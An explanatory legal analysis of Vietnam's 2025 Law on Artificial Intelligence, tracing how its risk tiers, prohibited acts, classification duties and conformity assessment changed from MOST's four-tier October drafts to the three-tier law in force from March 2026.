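# Risk tiers for AI systems in Vietnam's AI Law, from the 2025 drafts to the rules in force

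## Why Vietnam wrote an AI law and how risk tiers work

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15 (the AI Law), is the country's first statute devoted wholly to AI. The National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It covers the research, development, supply and use of AI systems and sorts those systems into three risk tiers (high, medium and low), each with different duties. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) drafted the law and leads its enforcement.

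Lawyers call this approach risk-based regulation because the law ranks systems by the harm they could do and attaches heavier duties to the higher ranks. A spam filter that fails sends a wanted email to the wrong folder, while a surgical robot that fails can injure a patient. A single set of rules for both would either burden the filter's maker with disproportionate tests and paperwork or let the robot into an operating theatre with hardly any checks. Tiers avoid this problem, but somebody has to decide which tier each system belongs to, and how well the tiers work depends heavily on who decides and who checks the decision.

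*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the Government's English translation, defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition is broad enough to cover both spam filters and robots. Article 9 bases a system's risk tier on its effect on human rights, safety and security, the sector where people use it, the number of users and the scale of its impact. How people use a system therefore matters at least as much as the technology. For example, the same image-recognition software could sort holiday photos or read chest X-rays, but only its use on X-rays could affect someone's life or health.

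### The five legal roles

Article 3 of the AI Law defines the people and organisations around a system:

- A developer designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model, algorithm or system, and directly controls its technical methods, training data or parameters.
- A provider puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, brand or trademark, whoever built it.
- A deployer uses a system under its control in professional, commercial or service work. Someone who uses AI privately, with no commercial purpose, is not a deployer.
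- A user interacts directly with a system or makes use of its output.
- An affected person is any person or organisation whose rights, life, health, property, reputation or access to services the system affects, directly or indirectly.

Suppose a start-up trains a model to detect tumours in scans, a medical-equipment company sells it under its own brand, and a hospital in Da Nang installs it. The start-up is the developer, the equipment company is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. The radiologist who reads the results is a user. The patient is an affected person, who may never know that the software exists. One firm can hold several roles. If the start-up sold the tool under its own name, it would be both developer and provider.

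Most duties that depend on a system's tier fall on its provider and deployer. Article 14, on high-risk systems, lists separate duties for providers, deployers and users, and none for developers. The law applies to a developer that never markets anything mainly when something goes wrong. After a serious incident, the developer must help repair, suspend or recall the system. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer compensates the victim first and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or the developer. Affected persons have no duties, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems must publish information for them about how the system works and what its risks are.

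### Checks before release and inspection afterwards

Article 10 requires providers to determine a system's risk tier themselves before it goes into use (self-classification). For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider must also compile a dossier supporting the classification and notify MOST through the national AI portal. A provider that cannot tell which tier applies may ask MOST for guidance. The deployer adopts the provider's classification, but if the deployer modifies the system in a way that creates new or higher risks, they must reclassify it together.

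Conformity assessment comes after self-classification has settled a system's tier. It checks whether a high-risk system meets the legal requirements for that tier, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 13 requires the assessment before a high-risk system goes into service and again after any significant change. For some high-risk systems, an outside body registered or recognised under the law must do the assessment (mandatory certification). For the rest, the provider may hire such a body or assess the system itself.

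Once a system is released, its tier determines how closely the authorities inspect it. They inspect high-risk systems periodically and whenever they see signs of a violation. They monitor medium-risk systems through reports, random samples or independent assessments. They check low-risk systems after an incident or a complaint, or when safety requires it. If they find discrepancies or a dishonest declaration, they can demand reclassification or further documents, or suspend the system's use.

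Checking AI systems before release can stop a dangerous one before it hurts anyone, but it also delays harmless ones. If systems are inspected only after release, they reach users sooner, but the first sign of a problem may be an injury. Vietnam checks high-risk systems both before and after release and leaves the rest mostly to later inspection. Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* presented the combination of self-assessment and later inspection as a way to balance control with innovation.

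The bottom tier looks like the weak point. Low-risk systems require no dossier or notification, so if a provider wrongly classifies its system as low-risk, MOST may well learn of the system only when somebody complains. The power to punish dishonest declarations is less useful here because the provider may not have declared anything.

### The AI chapter of June 2025

Vietnam already had rules on AI in the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) when work on the AI Law began. That law, passed on 14 June 2025, deals mostly with industrial policy, semiconductors and digital assets. The five articles of its Chapter IV set principles for AI, provided for a national strategy and gave two kinds of system special treatment.

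One category was high-risk systems, which in certain uses could cause serious harm to health, rights, public interests or social order. It excluded systems that performed specific tasks with a limited scope of impact, supported people in "optimizing work results", or checked finished human work for errors without replacing human decisions. These exclusions were broad. For example, the maker of a diagnostic aid could have argued that its product merely helped doctors do their work better.

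The other kind was the system "with significant impacts", which had multiple purposes, many users, many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a large volume of data. The chapter gave no figures for any of these. It required the Government to specify management requirements for both kinds in each sector, but not to define "large". Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam's AI Push* (2025) counted all remaining systems as a third category. For these, the chapter required little beyond following the general principles, telling people when they were dealing with an AI system, and putting identifying marks on certain AI-made products.

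The chapter lacked a procedure. It named six headings under which requirements would come, the last being "other necessary requirements", but nobody had to classify a system, notify a ministry of the result or pass a conformity assessment before release. It also listed fewer roles, covering those who develop, provide and implement AI systems but defining none for users or affected persons.

### Why a second law within months

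In late August 2025, the Government asked MOST to draft a separate AI law (Nguyen and Do, 2025, *Vietnam's draft AI Law*). The earlier chapter was not due to take effect until 1 January 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2025, *Vietnam digital technology law*), so the case for replacing it cannot have been based on how it worked in practice.

Nguyen and Do described the law's aim as a comprehensive regime that would protect rights, ensure security, raise competitiveness and close gaps in existing laws. Tilleke & Gibbins described the existing AI provisions as incomplete and fragmented across several laws and regulations. In November, the National Assembly's chairman, Tran Thanh Man, acknowledged that an AI chapter existed but argued that research, development, deployment and use still needed a full framework, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

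Vietnam's ambitions for AI were another reason for the law. The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam to pass first artificial intelligence law and unveil national strategy* quoted the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, comparing AI to electricity and the internet as national infrastructure. The same article reported a national goal for 2030 of ranking in the top three in Southeast Asia for AI research and development. The AI Law reflects these ambitions in long chapters on computing infrastructure, a development fund, training and support for companies.

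None of these statements identifies a particular article of the old chapter that had to be replaced. The gap in procedure is probably the most concrete reason available, since a law that names high-risk systems but gives no way to identify them needs much more work, whether by decree or by a new statute. The National Assembly's reviewing committee supported a new statute but did not think the bill had solved the problem of overlap. According to VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from MOST's own journal, the committee wanted clearer boundaries between the bill and the laws on data, science and the digital technology industry, and it expected that the pace of AI would soon force amendments.

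Article 33 of the AI Law repeals all of Chapter IV of the earlier law, along with that law's definition of an AI system, its clause promoting AI and its prohibition on harmful uses of AI. It also repeals one point in the earlier law's list of database contents. In the English translation, this is "Point d", which covers technology zones, but the intended point is probably the next one, đ in the Vietnamese alphabet, which covers AI systems.

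The AI Law repeals the AI chapter of the Law on Digital Technology Industry but leaves the rest of that law in force, including its rules on semiconductors and digital assets. The chapter was in force for two months, January and February 2026. MOST had planned to replace it on the day it took effect, since the October draft of the AI Law had a starting date of 1 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025). Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* correctly describes the new law as replacing the earlier AI provisions, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says they continue to apply alongside it.

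### The European pattern

The drafters' main foreign model was the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and, with exceptions for policing, live facial recognition in public places. It allows high-risk systems in fields such as health, education, recruitment and law enforcement, but their providers must meet requirements on quality, transparency and human oversight. They must also complete a conformity assessment, which they may often carry out themselves. Transparency rules apply to chatbots, deepfake generators and similar systems, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or its output. The Act leaves nearly all other systems, such as spam filters, unregulated, though it has separate rules for general-purpose models. Rajah & Tann Asia wrote that Vietnam took many of its concepts from the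 Act, while the minister, in VJST's account, spoke of selective borrowing. MOST's October drafts had four tiers with the top one banned, as in Europe; the final law has three tiers and a separate list of prohibited acts. The timetables differ more. In July 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, whereas Vietnam's AI Law contains no comparable delay for new systems.

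### What the law leaves out

Article 1 of Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) excludes AI activities that serve only (*chỉ*) national defence, security and cipher work (the state's use of cryptography to protect its secrets). A camera system built solely for the army is therefore exempt, but one that serves both a security agency and a commercial airport seems to be covered, at least for the airport's use.

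MOST's 6 October draft, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), also excluded in-house training, research, development and testing not aimed at the market or wide public release. The 10 October draft, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), limited that exclusion to work done entirely in-house. The reviewing committee later asked for rules on internal testing because, it said, a high-risk system can cause a serious technical failure or a cybersecurity problem even if it is never released. Article 1 of the final law has no exclusion for research. This matters less in practice than it may seem to, because classification, notification and conformity assessment are required only when a system is about to go into use.

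The 10 October draft extended state management to AI activities anywhere that affect users or organisations in Vietnam. The AI Law has narrower wording and applies to foreign organisations and individuals that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. It still covers foreign companies that supply the Vietnamese market, and Article 14 requires those with high-risk systems there to have a legal contact point in the country.

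### Timeline

- 14 June 2025: the National Assembly passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry, with its AI chapter.
- Late August 2025: the Government assigned the drafting of an AI law to MOST. On 29 August the minister announced that it would pass by the end of the year.
- Late September 2025: MOST published a draft. The drafts of 6 and 10 October followed, and public consultation ran until 20 October.
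- 7 November 2025: the Government sent its bill to the National Assembly under submission No. 1039/TTr-CP, which the Assembly's library lists as Chính phủ's *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025).
- 21 November 2025: the minister presented the bill to the full Assembly, still with four risk levels, as VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* reported.
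- 10 December 2025: the National Assembly passed the AI Law, now with three tiers.
- 1 January 2026: the Law on Digital Technology Industry took effect.
- 1 March 2026: the AI Law took effect and repealed the earlier AI chapter. Two days later came Decision 367/QD-TTg, an implementation plan that, according to VietnamPlus, includes a review of the implementing rules under the Law on Digital Technology Industry.
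- 15 August 2026: the Prime Minister's high-risk list, Decision 33/2026/QĐ-TTg with 46 entries, took effect, according to Morrison Foerster.

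## The ministry's October 2025 drafts: four tiers, the highest banned

MOST wrote its AI bill quickly and kept revising it during the public consultation. It posted a first draft on 29 September 2025, according to *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a submission on the bill by the law firm Lexcomm. The drafts of 6 and 10 October are laid out like finished laws of the Quốc hội (the National Assembly), with blanks for the number and date, but both still contain a bracketed note to list the other laws that needed amending. The 6 October draft also refers to clause 22 of an article that has only 20 clauses.

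MOST renumbered many articles between the two drafts, so two commentators who cite "Article 14" may mean different rules. Article 14 covers the Prime Minister's high-risk lists in the 6 October draft and the bans in the 10 October draft.

| Subject | Articles in the 6 October draft | Articles in the 10 October draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four tiers | 10 | 10 |
| Transparency, labels and explanations | 11 | 12 |
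| Banned systems | 12 | 14 |
| Self-classification and consultation | 13 | 11 |
| Lists of high-risk systems | 14, 15 | 15 |
| Duties for high-risk systems | 16, 17 | 16, 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 18 | 18 |
| Medium and low risk | 19, 20 | 19 |
| General-purpose models | 21–23 | 20–22 |
| Registration | 24 | 23 |
| Impact assessment | 44 | 43 |
| Penalties and liability | 47–49 | 46–48 |
| Transition and start dates | 54, 56 | 54, 56 |

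### The four tiers

Article 10 of the 6 October draft defined the tiers as follows:

- Unacceptable risk: the system's design, development or use could seriously affect national security, public order and safety, ethics, culture or human rights, in ways that nobody could repair or reduce. Systems that carried out, supported or facilitated illegal acts also belonged here.
- High risk: the system could do considerable harm to life, health, the lawful rights and interests of people or organisations, or other important public interests. A list from the Prime Minister would identify these systems.
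- Medium risk: the system could deceive, confuse or manipulate users because they did not realise that they were dealing with AI or with AI-made content. Systems whose nature was obvious from the context were exempt.
- Low risk: every other system.

The medium tier depends on what users know, while the tiers above it depend mainly on how much harm a system could do. A customer-service chatbot that gives harmless answers would still be medium-risk if customers could mistake it for a person.

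The 10 October draft reworded the top tier to cover systems that could cause serious, irreparable harm to human rights, national security or public order and safety, and systems used for acts that the law strictly prohibits. It dropped the references to ethics and culture, which matters because almost any controversial film or image generator could offend somebody's idea of either. It also dropped the words "supported or facilitated". But the new wording did not require a system to be designed for crime, so it could still cover a general-purpose chatbot that a fraudster used to write scam messages.

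The same draft removed the Prime Minister's list from the definition of high risk and kept it only to decide how each high-risk system would be checked. A system could therefore meet the definition without appearing on the list, and its provider would not know which kind of check applied.

### The banned systems

Article 12 of the 6 October draft prohibited anyone from marketing or deploying certain systems, or from using them commercially or with large-scale effects. It listed:

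- deliberate manipulation of people's thinking or behaviour that takes away their autonomy and leads to physical or mental harm
- social scoring of individuals by state bodies, organisations or businesses that leads to unfavourable or unfair treatment in unrelated areas of life
- exploitation of the weaknesses of particular groups, due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, to steer their behaviour in ways that harm them or others
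- large face-recognition databases built by unlawfully collecting images in bulk from the internet or surveillance cameras
- production or distribution of AI-made fake content that could seriously endanger public order, safety or national security
- development or use of AI systems to oppose the State
- any other system on a list of banned systems from the Prime Minister.

Several of these bans are narrower than they first appear. The ban on social scoring would not apply to a bank that scores customers on their loan repayments, because the bank would be using the score in a related area. The ban on face databases covers only unlawful collection, so a police database with a legal basis would be allowed. The ban on using AI to oppose the State has no such limits. It depends on the user's political purpose, which neither draft defines, and not on how the system works.

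Research on all these systems remained legal as long as it took place in a controlled environment, had no contact with the public and did not harm anyone's lawful rights. A university could therefore have built a manipulative chatbot to study defences against it, but could not have tested it on the public.

Article 14 of the 10 October draft kept the first six bans almost word for word, but it prohibited release or use in any form, so the bans now covered small-scale and non-commercial use. It replaced the Prime Minister's power to add systems with a reference to systems for acts that the law already prohibits. It also dropped the conditions for research. This probably helped researchers, because Article 1 excluded systems developed or used for research, training and scientific development from the whole law, and no longer required research to be their only purpose.

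Another ban may have disappeared earlier. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations* (2025), which republishes Nguyen and Do's article on the late-September version, gave real-time biometric identification in public places without safeguards (for example, by cameras that recognise passers-by) as an example of a prohibited system. Neither October draft lists it among the bans.

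### The route to market for a high-risk system

Suppose a foreign company wanted to sell diagnostic software to Vietnamese hospitals. Under the 6 October draft, it would have had to go through these steps:

1. The company, or the importer bringing the software into Vietnam, would classify it using criteria from the Government, compile a technical file and take responsibility for the result.
2. If the company could not tell whether the software was on the high-risk list, it could send the file to MOST through the national AI portal and ask for guidance and confirmation.
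3. It would check two lists from the Prime Minister. One would name the groups of high-risk systems, and the other would name the high-risk systems that needed a conformity assessment before release.
4. It would appoint a representative in Vietnam to carry out its duties and deal with the authorities.
5. It would assess the software's impact on human rights, privacy, fairness, safety and vulnerable groups, including the danger of bias and how to prevent it.
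6. It would set up risk management, data checks, human oversight and automatic logs of the software's operation. After an accident or in a dispute, the authorities and courts could demand the logs.
7. It would register the software in the national database of AI systems, which would make basic information about it public.
8. If the software was on the second list, a designated or recognised body would carry out the conformity assessment. Otherwise, the company would assess the software itself, keep the records and be subject to later inspection.

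The draft gave providers and deployers the same general duties without dividing the work between them. A hospital that bought AI software would therefore have shared responsibility for the quality of training data it had probably never seen.

The conformity assessment in the last step could take three forms. The first was certification under Vietnam's law on standards and technical regulations. The second was a controlled trial, or sandbox, in which a company tests a product in real conditions but with limits on time, scale and users. The third was recognition of a certificate or inspection the system already had under its own sector's rules, such as those for medical devices. The clause was confusing about trials, because it also treated a successful trial only as grounds for a shorter assessment. The 10 October draft resolved this by letting trials supply technical data for an assessment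 but not replace certification.

That draft also extended conformity assessment to every high-risk system. An outside body would certify some of them, and providers would assess the rest themselves and sign a declaration of conformity. The Prime Minister would decide which systems belonged in which group. The practical change was modest for self-assessed systems, because the earlier draft had already required their providers to assess them. But these systems now had to pass the assessment before release, so providers could no longer sell first and complete the paperwork afterwards.

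The registration and logging requirements changed little. A provider that consulted MOST would now receive an answer with legal force. Impact assessment became a duty of state bodies only, so a private bank with a high-risk lending system would have had to assess its impact under the 6 October draft but not under the 10 October one.

The 6 October draft would have required high-risk systems in critical sectors to store and process their data in Vietnam, unless a law or treaty provided otherwise. It also gave preference in those sectors to domestic technology or technology from approved partners. MOST removed both rules four days later but added requirements for foreign providers. Those with high-risk systems would have to set up a legal entity or appoint an agent in Vietnam, and those with medium-risk systems would need at least a contact point there.

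### When the risk changes after release

A system can become more dangerous after its release, for example when a hospital starts using an appointment-booking tool to decide which patients need urgent care. Article 13 of the 6 October draft required the provider or deployer to reclassify a system if a significant change altered its risk tier, and to report the change to the authorities within five working days of discovering or being told of it. If the system was on the list for conformity assessment before release, the provider or deployer also had to suspend it immediately and meet the new tier's requirements before restarting it. Other systems could keep running under conditions during a transition period.

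The draft defined a significant change as one that the original conformity assessment had not foreseen and that affected compliance or the system's assessed purpose. A model's continued learning from new data would not count as a significant change if the provider had described and assessed it in advance. Without this exception, a system that updates itself daily could never stay on the market, but the exception also gave providers a reason to describe future updates as broadly as possible.

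The 10 October draft had neither the five-day deadline nor the automatic suspension. It still required providers and deployers to monitor high-risk systems and report significant changes, but left the Government to set the procedure for reclassification later.

### Medium risk, low risk and the right to an explanation

The main duties for medium-risk systems concerned transparency. Under Article 11 of the 6 October draft, providers had to give deployers the means to tell users that they were dealing with AI. Text, images, audio and video that AI had made or substantially altered needed a machine-readable label when published widely. Realistic imitations of actual people, places or events also needed technical measures for tracing their origin.

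The authorities would inspect medium-risk systems only after release. After a serious incident, a collective complaint or the discovery of unexpected danger, they could move a medium-risk system up to high risk, but they would have to give their reasons in writing and publish the decision. Low-risk systems would face only voluntary codes and standards. If a low-risk system moved up a tier, its provider and deployer would have at most 12 months to adapt. The 10 October draft merged the articles on the two tiers and left out the power to move a medium-risk system up and the 12-month limit.

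Both drafts gave people affected by a high-risk system's decision the right to a reasonable explanation of where the input data came from, how the system processed them and the grounds for the result. Someone refused a loan could have asked which records the bank's system had used and why they led to a refusal. But the explanation could not reveal state secrets, trade secrets or protected personal data, and a company could have argued that its scoring method was a trade secret. The 10 October draft required an answer within a "reasonable" time, but Lexcomm pointed out that it did not specify how long the provider or deployer had to reply or where to send a request.

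### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many kinds of tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products. Since the same model could power both a joke generator and a medical adviser, its risk is hard to judge by use alone. The drafts therefore regulated these models separately from the four tiers.

The 6 October draft required providers of such models to document their training, testing and limits, adopt a policy on intellectual property, and inform the companies that built on them. Stricter rules applied to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could have significant effects on the economy, society, safety, rights or the environment, and that these effects could spread widely or across borders. A model could qualify in any of three ways:

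- the total computing power used to train it exceeded a threshold set by the Government
- it had a significant actual impact in Vietnam, judged by its number of users, fields of use or potential to spread harmful content
- the National Committee on AI, a body chaired by the Prime Minister, designated it, even if it was below the threshold.

The draft required providers of these models to evaluate them with standard tools, test them by simulating attacks or misuse, monitor their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. A provider whose model exceeded the computing threshold had to notify the authorities before release but could argue that the model posed no systemic risk. The draft left the threshold for the Government to set within six months of the law taking effect.

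Models with publicly available parameters were exempt from the duties to document training and inform other companies, unless they posed systemic risk. The exemption also did not cover anyone who built a high-risk system around an open model and sold it under their own brand. This made sense because people who release an open model for free cannot control what others do with it, whereas a company selling a medical product based on it can.

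The 10 October draft dropped the duty to have an intellectual property policy and the six-month deadline. It added a duty to make AI-generated content identifiable and let the authorities suspend a model with systemic risk, withdraw it or ban it from the Vietnamese market. Companies could no longer excuse harm caused by their own system on the grounds that they had built it on somebody else's model.

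### Penalties, compensation and start dates

Neither October draft set fines. Both referred to existing administrative and criminal law and left further details to the Government. According to Baker McKenzie, the late-September version based fines for serious violations by large organisations on a percentage of their worldwide revenue in the previous year.

Both drafts made providers and deployers of high-risk systems strictly liable to compensate for damage, which normally means that they must pay even if they did nothing wrong. However, they were exempt if they could prove that they had taken all the required risk-management measures. This exception made the rule closer to a presumption of fault than to strict liability, and it would have made good records very valuable.

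The 10 October draft made insurance or an equivalent financial guarantee compulsory for high-risk systems, whereas the earlier draft had only encouraged it. It also allowed courts to presume that a system had caused the damage, but only after the victim had proved both the damage and its connection with the system, so the presumption would have added little.

Both drafts had the same timetable:

- 1 January 2026: the law takes effect.
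- 1 January 2027: the bans take effect.
- 1 July 2027: the duties for high-risk systems apply in full.
- 1 July 2029: high-risk systems that were in use before the law took effect must have completed registration and conformity assessment.

The last date follows Baker McKenzie's assumption that the 24-month transition for existing systems starts with the high-risk duties. The drafts counted it from the day "Chapter II" took effect, but parts of that chapter were to take effect on different dates. The labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes had no delay, so they would have applied a year before the ban on systems that MOST considered too dangerous to allow.

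### What businesses said in the consultation

MOST, the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI) and a National Assembly committee held a workshop on the bill in Hanoi on 15 October, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam needs legal framework for safe, transparent AI development*. Song (2025) reports in *Vietnam's AI law* that VCCI's deputy secretary-general, Dau Anh Tuan, warned that "legal rigidity will stifle creativity".

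Cost was a common complaint. Lexcomm feared that self-classification and conformity assessment would burden companies with thousands of models worldwide, and suggested limiting both to systems on the Prime Minister's list or likely to be added to it. This would have saved work, but providers would still have had to check whether each system was likely to be listed. In *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, Trần (2025), writing as chief adviser on responsible AI at the IT company FPT Software, shared the concern and added that providers might classify similar systems inconsistently. Trần wanted companies to be free to hire outside assessors, and proposed a short notification or registration before release instead of a licence. Both drafts already offered some relief, including free template documents and reduced assessment fees.

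Trần also asked for a transition period of 12 to 18 months for existing systems, although both drafts gave high-risk systems 24 months. The submission cites the 10 October draft but uses article numbers from the 6 October draft. If a specialist at a large technology company could mix up the versions, smaller firms probably struggled to keep up too.

Other comments concerned vague wording. Lexcomm asked how anyone could determine when a person had lost their autonomy, or what counted as mental harm, and noted that Vietnamese law did not define social credit scoring. These objections seem strong because a company needs to know before release whether its product is illegal. Lexcomm also worried that the 10 October draft had removed the Government's task of specifying how to label AI content. MOST had in fact moved most of that task to Article 51, but had dropped its earlier promise of reasonable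 exemptions. The legal information service LuatVietnam asked in *Một số góp ý với Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) how much AI involvement would require a label, and wanted more flexible pre-release checks that would not delay new products.

Commentators disagreed about how closely to follow Europe. Lexcomm wanted the high-risk list to name specific uses within each sector, as the EU's does, and the definition of systemic risk to be closer to the EU's. This would help multinational companies reuse their European paperwork. Trần also favoured international compatibility but warned that applying the EU's AI Act or international standards immediately was difficult even for highly developed countries, and that Vietnam lacked people who understood both the technology and the law.

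The later texts are the nearest thing to a reply from MOST. The AI Law's rules on notification and outside assessors are close to what Trần had proposed, but the law does not include Lexcomm's suggestion to limit self-classification to systems on or near the high-risk list.

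## From four tiers to three: the bill and the law of December 2025

The Government's November bill had 36 articles, compared with at least 56 in each of MOST's October drafts, and left more of the detail to later decrees. It had four risk tiers both when the minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented it on 17 November 2025 to the Standing Committee, which runs the National Assembly's business between sessions, and when he presented it to the full Assembly four days later.

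The bill defined the top tier much as the 10 October draft had, according to VJST's *The Law on Artificial Intelligence must ensure four key pillars* (2025), except that it referred to systems designed for prohibited acts rather than used for them. Nobody could develop, provide, deploy or use such a system in Vietnam. VJST listed four kinds:

- systems designed for prohibited acts
- systems that used fake or simulated people or events to deceive or manipulate, causing serious harm
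- systems that exploited the weaknesses of vulnerable groups
- systems that created or spread fake content that threatened national security or public order.

Both October drafts had explicitly banned social scoring and unlawfully collected face databases. Neither ban appears in this list or in the similar one in The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*. Both lists are press summaries, so the bill may have named more systems. But the four kinds listed closely match four clauses of the final law, which suggests that the two bans were dropped before deputies saw the text.

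According to VietNamNet, providers had to classify their systems before release and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) of those that were medium or high risk. This requirement was new for medium-risk systems, because the 10 October draft had required registration only for high-risk systems and encouraged it for the rest.

Viet Nam News' *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector* reported that the bill also set maximum fines of 2 billion dong (about US$75,800) for organisations and 1 billion for individuals. For serious violations, however, an organisation could be fined up to 2% of its previous year's revenue, which would be 20 billion dong for a company with revenue of 1,000 billion. The final law doesn't specify the size of fines and leaves administrative penalties to the Government.

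### What the reviewing committee wanted

Deputies strongly supported the bill in group discussions on 21 November, partly because they feared that Vietnam would fall behind, according to VietnamPlus' *Bill lays legal groundwork for responsible AI development*. The Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment raised the detailed objections in its review, which its chairwoman, Nguyen Thanh Hai, presented.

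The committee wanted less paperwork before release. It argued that requiring technical records and activity logs at that stage would raise costs, slow innovation and deter investors, according to Anh Huy's *Proposal to add regulations prohibiting the use of AI to manipulate elections*. It asked for a strong shift towards later inspection, but also for rules on internal testing, which would apply even earlier. The final law goes only partway towards reducing the paperwork. Providers of high-risk systems must still keep technical files and logs, but only as far as conformity assessment and later inspection require, and the duty to notify MOST remains.

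The committee also asked for clearer quantitative or qualitative criteria for classifying risk, according to The Hanoi Times. The law lists criteria but sets no numerical thresholds. The committee wanted the prohibited acts to include election manipulation, political incitement, and fake images or videos made for fraud or insult. The law names none of these, although its broader clauses probably cover most of them.

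Ninh Gia (2025), in *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the committee also wanted retraining for workers if an AI application led to mass layoffs. The law has no such rule. The committee also wanted the law to distinguish between deliberate harm, unintentional faults and faults that nobody could have foreseen. The law makes a few such distinctions. For example, an outsider who hacks a system and causes damage must pay for it, but a provider or deployer whose own fault let the hacker in shares the liability.

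### When the fourth tier disappeared

The minister still described four tiers in a speech on 21 November, VietNamNet reported, but the law the Assembly passed on 10 December had three. 429 of 434 deputies voted in favour, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam’s National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025).

An undated English copy of the bill on Compliance Hub Wiki has a blank where the law's number should be and a heading that describes it as a draft submitted for approval. It already has three tiers and a separate article on prohibited acts, in nearly the same words as the law, so it is almost certainly a late version of the bill. It is not a reliable substitute for the law. Its first article exempts AI that serves only "critical infrastructure", whereas the law exempts cipher work. The difference is probably due to a mistranslation, but a power company relying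 on this copy could wrongly conclude that it was exempt.

The exact date of the change is less clear. The library record for the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo lần 1, 2* (2025) lists a first and a second version of the bill from the same session. Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including measures regarding prohibited acts* lists a text with a separate Article 7 on prohibited acts under 27 November, the day of the main debate. The revision may have been ready by then, but the four-tier bill could also have had such an article.

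VJST, Anh Huy, Ninh Gia and The Hanoi Times all reported the committee's requests, and none mentioned a request to drop a tier. The best guess is that the banned tier had become redundant. The committee wanted a longer list of prohibited acts that would also cover users' behaviour, and a separate article could do this more easily than a category of systems. Once the law had that article, a banned tier would have repeated much of it.

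### The three tiers

Article 9 of the AI Law, in VGP's translation, defines the tiers as follows:

- High risk: the system could cause significant harm to life, health, the lawful rights and interests of people or organisations, national or public interests, or national security.
- Medium risk: the system could confuse, influence or manipulate users because they do not realise that they are dealing with an AI system or with content it has generated.
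- Low risk: every other system.

The article's criteria of impact, sector, users and scale do not settle every case. A wrong mark from an essay-marking program does little harm when one teacher uses it for practice exercises, but the program could affect a whole year group's future if the authorities use it for a national university entrance exam. Article 6 also singles out education for stricter risk management. The criteria point to high risk for the exam, but the article gives them no weights, so a program that marks end-of-year tests at 50 schools could be hard to classify. Under the 10 October draft, providers would also have considered a system's autonomy and ability to learn, which are not among the law's criteria.

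The high tier now covers some systems that the drafts might have banned. For example, software that controls a national power grid arguably met the old definition of unacceptable risk, even if nobody intended harm, because its failure could do irreparable damage. The law classifies it as high-risk, and its provider may release it after meeting the requirements.

The definitions of high and medium risk overlap. A chatbot that gives medical advice could meet both, because it could injure a patient and could also be mistaken for a doctor. The 10 October draft avoided this overlap by limiting the medium tier to systems that were not in a higher tier. The law has no such limit, but providers should presumably classify such systems as high risk, because high-risk systems must meet the transparency rules too.

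### From banned systems to prohibited acts

Article 7 prohibits:

- misusing or taking over AI systems to break the law or infringe other people's lawful rights and interests
- developing, providing, deploying or using AI systems for any of four purposes: to commit acts that the law prohibits; to deceive or manipulate people deliberately and systematically, with fake elements or simulations of real people or events, causing serious harm; to exploit vulnerable groups in ways that harm them or others; or to create or spread fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order
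- collecting, processing or using data for AI in breach of the laws on data, personal data, intellectual property or cybersecurity
- obstructing, disabling or distorting the human oversight that the law requires
- hiding information that the law requires people to disclose, or removing or falsifying required labels and warnings
- using research, testing or assessment as a cover for illegal acts.

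When a law bans a class of AI system, inspectors look at what the software is and does, and nobody may sell it if it belongs to that class. A ban on a purpose or an act instead depends on what a person does and why. Under Article 7, a scammer who uses voice-cloning software to imitate a daughter begging her mother for money breaks the law, but a studio that uses the same software to dub a film does not.

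This protects useful tools but makes early enforcement harder. To stop a developer before anyone gets hurt, the authorities must show that the developer built the system for a prohibited purpose, and few developers will document such a purpose. The purpose is easier to prove once victims have come forward, but by then the ban has failed to protect them.

The change is smaller than it looks. Some of the October bans already depended on intent, and Article 7 still covers development and supply as well as use. The main provision dropped was the open-ended ban on systems capable of severe, irreparable harm. But Article 7 also covers conduct that a list of banned systems could not, such as a factory manager disabling the human override on a legal robot.

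Tilleke & Gibbins read the three tiers as covering only systems that are otherwise lawful, and argued that this makes classification less ambiguous and enforcement more predictable. Classification is probably clearer, since providers no longer have to distinguish high risk from unacceptable risk. But enforcement may not be more predictable, because the prohibited purposes include every act that other laws prohibit, and someone still has to prove the purpose.

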